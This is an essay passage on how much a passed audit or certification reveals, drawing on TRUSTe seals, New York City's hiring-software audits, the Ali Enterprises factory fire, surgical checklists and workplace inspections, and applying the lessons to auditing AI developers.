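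TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, while BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, did better, but the evidence is thin because even if its sites had been no better than the rest, there would still have been three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time.

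TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. But a 12% failure rate doesn't show that a check is strict. In the example of the AI developers, it would mean that 72% of the unsound ones had passed. The changes may still have improved some sites, which Edelman's comparison can't show. SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board Edelman sat on, also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not limit, such as the number of emails a site sent, so some of the failing sites may have kept every promise that TRUSTe checked. Edelman replied that ordinary users treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so part of the problem was that they read too much into it.

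TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 61 sites with the seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploited. A certificate for AI companies could decline in the same way if its first holders are unusually careful. Strict certifiers can also lose business. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

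### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

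Some early news reports said that the law would make companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that the audits could not support such claims. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. This missing data can change the result. If another 50 women had applied in the example above without recording their sex, counting them would lower the ratio for women from 0.8 to 0.53 if none of them advanced, or raise it to 1.2 if all of them did.

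Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes the missing applicants all came from one group and that the tool rejected them all, which is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors had no real applicants to study and used scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that contained few or none of its own decisions. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure. They did not measure what employers or job seekers believed after reading such an audit, but research on the expectation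 gap in financial auditing suggests that many readers would take "passed" to mean the tool was fair.

Employers also had a choice about what to publish. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 had broken it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then withheld it. The published audits may therefore have come mostly from employers with favorable results. Some employers did publish unfavorable ones, since Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger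 sample. That is compatible with the 9 in 386 because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

The city's own checks were not much help. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review of the city's enforcement by the state comptroller, who audits public agencies. City staff had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so a better checklist might not have helped. The comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

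The agency accepted most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale, another law firm, reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects the agency to be more aggressive.

### Audit as a ritual

The best-known general criticism of such checks comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power argued that auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine the systems it uses to control itself. The organisation responds by producing policies, logs and signatures that are easy to audit, whether or not its work improves. The auditor's report then reassures outsiders. When a disaster shows the reassurance was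 misplaced, officials tend to demand more auditing, and few ask whether auditing can work.

Power drew mainly on British companies and public services and did not measure how often audits turn into rituals, so his argument is useful mainly as a warning about what to look for. An AI developer could respond to a checklist by hiring people to write test reports or to run better tests, and either would produce impressive documentation.

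### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 20 August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. On 11 September the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* describes a building with no fire alarms, grids on the windows and two permanently locked exits on the second floor. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to a local company and had never visited the factory itself.

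The factory staged much of what the inspectors saw. Survivors recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors. Aleem Ahmed, a worker, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors visited. According to SOMO's *Companies’ blind faith in failed auditing model*, the auditors also missed falsified records of fire drills. The factory had a financial reason to pass as well. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* reports that a subsidy for SA8000 inspections was payable in full only if the factory won the certificate.

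Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, defended itself by saying that false documents and pressure on workers are hard to detect, and that government inspectors face the same problems (quoted in Partners for Dignity & Rights' *The Karachi Fire*, 2012). This is a fair point about interviews, but anyone can check whether a door is locked. Comparing the factory's headcount with its social security registrations would also have raised questions, since it employed thousands of people but had registered only 268.

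In June 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted two men who had been convicted of arson in 2020, according to The News' *SC acquits two convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case* (2026). Whoever started the fire, the certificate failed to reveal that the exits were locked, which meant any serious fire could have killed many people.

The certificate may also have discouraged others from checking the factory more closely. *The human Price* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that the owners' lawyer cited it in their defence. In *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*, the campaigners argue that it left the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, with no incentive to improve safety. This is plausible, but nobody knows what KiK would have done if the factory had been refused the certificate.

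Private seals have displaced scrutiny more visibly in public policy. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed certifiers such as TRUSTe as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman notes that some of TRUSTe's founding companies had wanted this outcome. Still, the evidence that passing a check stops people from investigating comes mostly from individual examples, including the Nimrod's safety case. There is stronger evidence that weak firms seek badges and that readers misunderstand them.

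### Surgical checklists and hospital accreditation

Medicine has better evidence because hospitals count deaths. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues published the first large trial of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, whose 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a study of hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that had adopted such checklists. Both studies compared patients treated before and after the checklists were introduced.

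| | First trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, falling to 0.8% | 0.71%, falling to 0.65% (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | 11.0%, falling to 7.0% | 3.86%, falling to 3.82% (not statistically significant) |

One explanation for the difference is how the hospitals introduced the list. The hospitals in the first trial had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist but did not require any particular training. Ontario's patients also faced lower risks to begin with, so there was less to improve. The first trial may have exaggerated the benefit, since it had no separate control group and staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's result still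 leaves room for a worthwhile reduction in deaths, though not one as large as the first trial's, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

Later evidence suggests that the list can work. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. But a completed form doesn't show that a team used the list. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the steps before the first incision. No team completed all 13 steps, and the average was four, so an outsider who relied on the hospital's records would have been falsely assured.

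Hospital accreditation is closer to auditing an AI developer, because outsiders assess the hospital against a published list of standards. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no effect, and none found overall harm. These studies mostly show association, and a well-run hospital is likely both to meet the standards and to keep patients alive. A Danish study described in *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found fewer deaths within 30 days at hospitals that met more of the standards, but no difference in emergency readmissions.

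The choice of accreditor may matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals under two American accreditors on 24 measures and found a statistically significant difference on only one, deaths from heart failure. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 comparisons. The study included no unaccredited hospitals, so it can't show whether accreditation itself helps.

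### Randomly assigned workplace inspections

Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so studies can misleadingly link inspections with more injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided much of this problem by studying workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random within dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

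The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the full list the agency had drawn its random sample from, so they chose the comparison workplaces by matching. Later studies with other designs also found that inspections reduced injuries. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random and found that each one prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used a cutoff that made inspections more likely at workplaces just above it, and estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 serious cases per 100 full-time workers.

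These inspectors walked around the workplace and could fine the owner, so the results provide little evidence about reading a developer's documents. They do show that a check can make people safer by changing what firms do, even if outsiders learn little from a pass.

### What even a shallow check can do

The fear of getting caught can discourage a company from lying even if the check misses most lies. Suppose a developer expects to gain $150,000 from a false statement and would pay a $1 million penalty if a reviewer found it. A reviewer using the lenient checklist, which 80% of unsound developers pass, would catch one false statement in five. The expected penalty would be $200,000, which is more than the developer expects to gain. That would not be enough to deter a lie that protected a model release worth $100 million, unless the developer also feared something larger, such as lawsuits,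 lost customers or personal liability for its executives.

Deterrence also raises the confidence that a pass justifies. If the lenient checklist led a third of unsound developers to become sound, the share of sound developers would rise from 70% to 80%, and confidence after a pass should be about 83% instead of 73%. People who judge a checklist only by how many unsound developers it catches will therefore underestimate its value.

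A shallow check also creates records, such as signed statements, that a court can use later. In the PIP case, old purchasing records helped French courts find the certifier at fault. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that after the Karachi fire, Pakistani workers' representatives and European rights groups filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian authorities. But when labour groups asked for the audit reports in 2012, the organisations involved cited confidentiality. Records are much more useful if the law specifies who can obtain them.

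The simplest benefit of the checklist comes from the firms that fail it. Failing the lenient checklist should lower confidence from 70% to 37%, while passing raises it by only three points. A procurement officer who asks a seller for a dated test report and gets only a brochure therefore has reason to be much less confident in that seller. A few sound companies will fail too, especially new ones that do good work but keep poor records, so the officer should give the seller a chance to explain.

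### When a checklist is informative

Passing a check is most informative when unsound firms often fail it. A buyer should ask the certifier how many applicants failed, how many of those passed on a second attempt, and whether it has ever withdrawn a certificate. TRUSTe, for example, had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

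The items on the list should also affect outcomes. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. Deaths were also lower at hospitals that met the criteria for patient care, which include diagnosis, treatment and surgery. The fall over time may partly reflect advances in medicine, but the link with those criteria suggests which items are worth checking. For an AI developer, "outside testers tried to break the safeguards, and staff fixed what they found" is probably a better item than "the company has a safety committee".

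Unannounced visits make it harder to fake compliance, as the fire extinguishers in Karachi illustrate, but they don't eliminate the problem. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied surprise accreditation visits to American hospitals and found that 7.0% of patients admitted during the week of a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% in the weeks before and after. Staff seem to have taken more care while the inspectors were there. An auditor of an AI developer can avoid part of this effect by choosing past dates at random and asking for the logs from those days.

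Publishing one firm's safety failures can affect other firms that nobody inspected. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about serious violations. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases above and below the penalty level that triggered a press release, and estimated that one release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. According to the American Economic Association, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations afterwards, but only where they faced a threat of union action. Publishing an AI developer's failure may likewise change little unless customers, staff or insurers act on it. By contrast, an audit of Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory in Dhaka, found safety violations, but SOMO reports that the findings went into a confidential database and nobody followed them up. A fire there in November 2012 killed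 more than 100 workers.

Finally, the report should state what the auditor did not examine, with numbers if possible. New York's law requires auditors to give the number of applicants whose race or sex they did not know. Gerchick and colleagues needed that number to calculate how much those applicants might change the results. An audit report on Tern's developer could include a similar line, such as "The company ran 34 tests of dangerous capabilities, and we examined nine."

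### Whether a weak check is better than none

Supporters of light checks often argue that some scrutiny must be better than none. For that to be true in every case, four things would have to hold:

1. A pass makes it more likely that a firm is sound.
2. People who hear of a pass raise their confidence no further than the evidence supports.
3. Firms become safer because of the check, or at least no more dangerous.
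4. The check does not replace a better one.

TRUSTe's seal shows that passing a check doesn't always make something more likely to be sound. Still, a visitor who knew Edelman's figures could have used the seal as a warning. Supporters of weak checks are right that these checks don't harm ideal readers, because more information can't hurt someone who interprets it correctly and can ignore it without effort.

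Real readers may be overconfident, and this can leave them worse off than if there had been no check. Suppose an insurer earns $1 million on a policy for a sound developer and loses $5 million on one for an unsound developer. It should sell a policy only if the chance that the developer is sound is above 83%. With no check, the chance is 70%, so the insurer declines and loses nothing. If the developer passes the lenient checklist, the chance rises only to 73%, but an insurer who believes it is 90% will sell the policy and lose about $590,000 on average.

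The effect of checklists on firms' behaviour is easier to defend. The workplace studies found real improvements, and a developer that has to fill in a form about its tests may run one it would otherwise have skipped. But checklists can also take staff away from work that isn't on the list, as when a small safety team spends a month preparing documents for an auditor instead of looking for dangerous capabilities.

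A weak check can displace a better one only if the better one would otherwise have happened. For many small companies, and for risks that no law covers, it probably would not have. But if a legislature is choosing between a document review and an inspection with access to the model, choosing the review may delay the inspection for years. Lawmakers can limit this risk by giving the document review an expiry date and stating in the law that a pass does not protect a company from further investigation.
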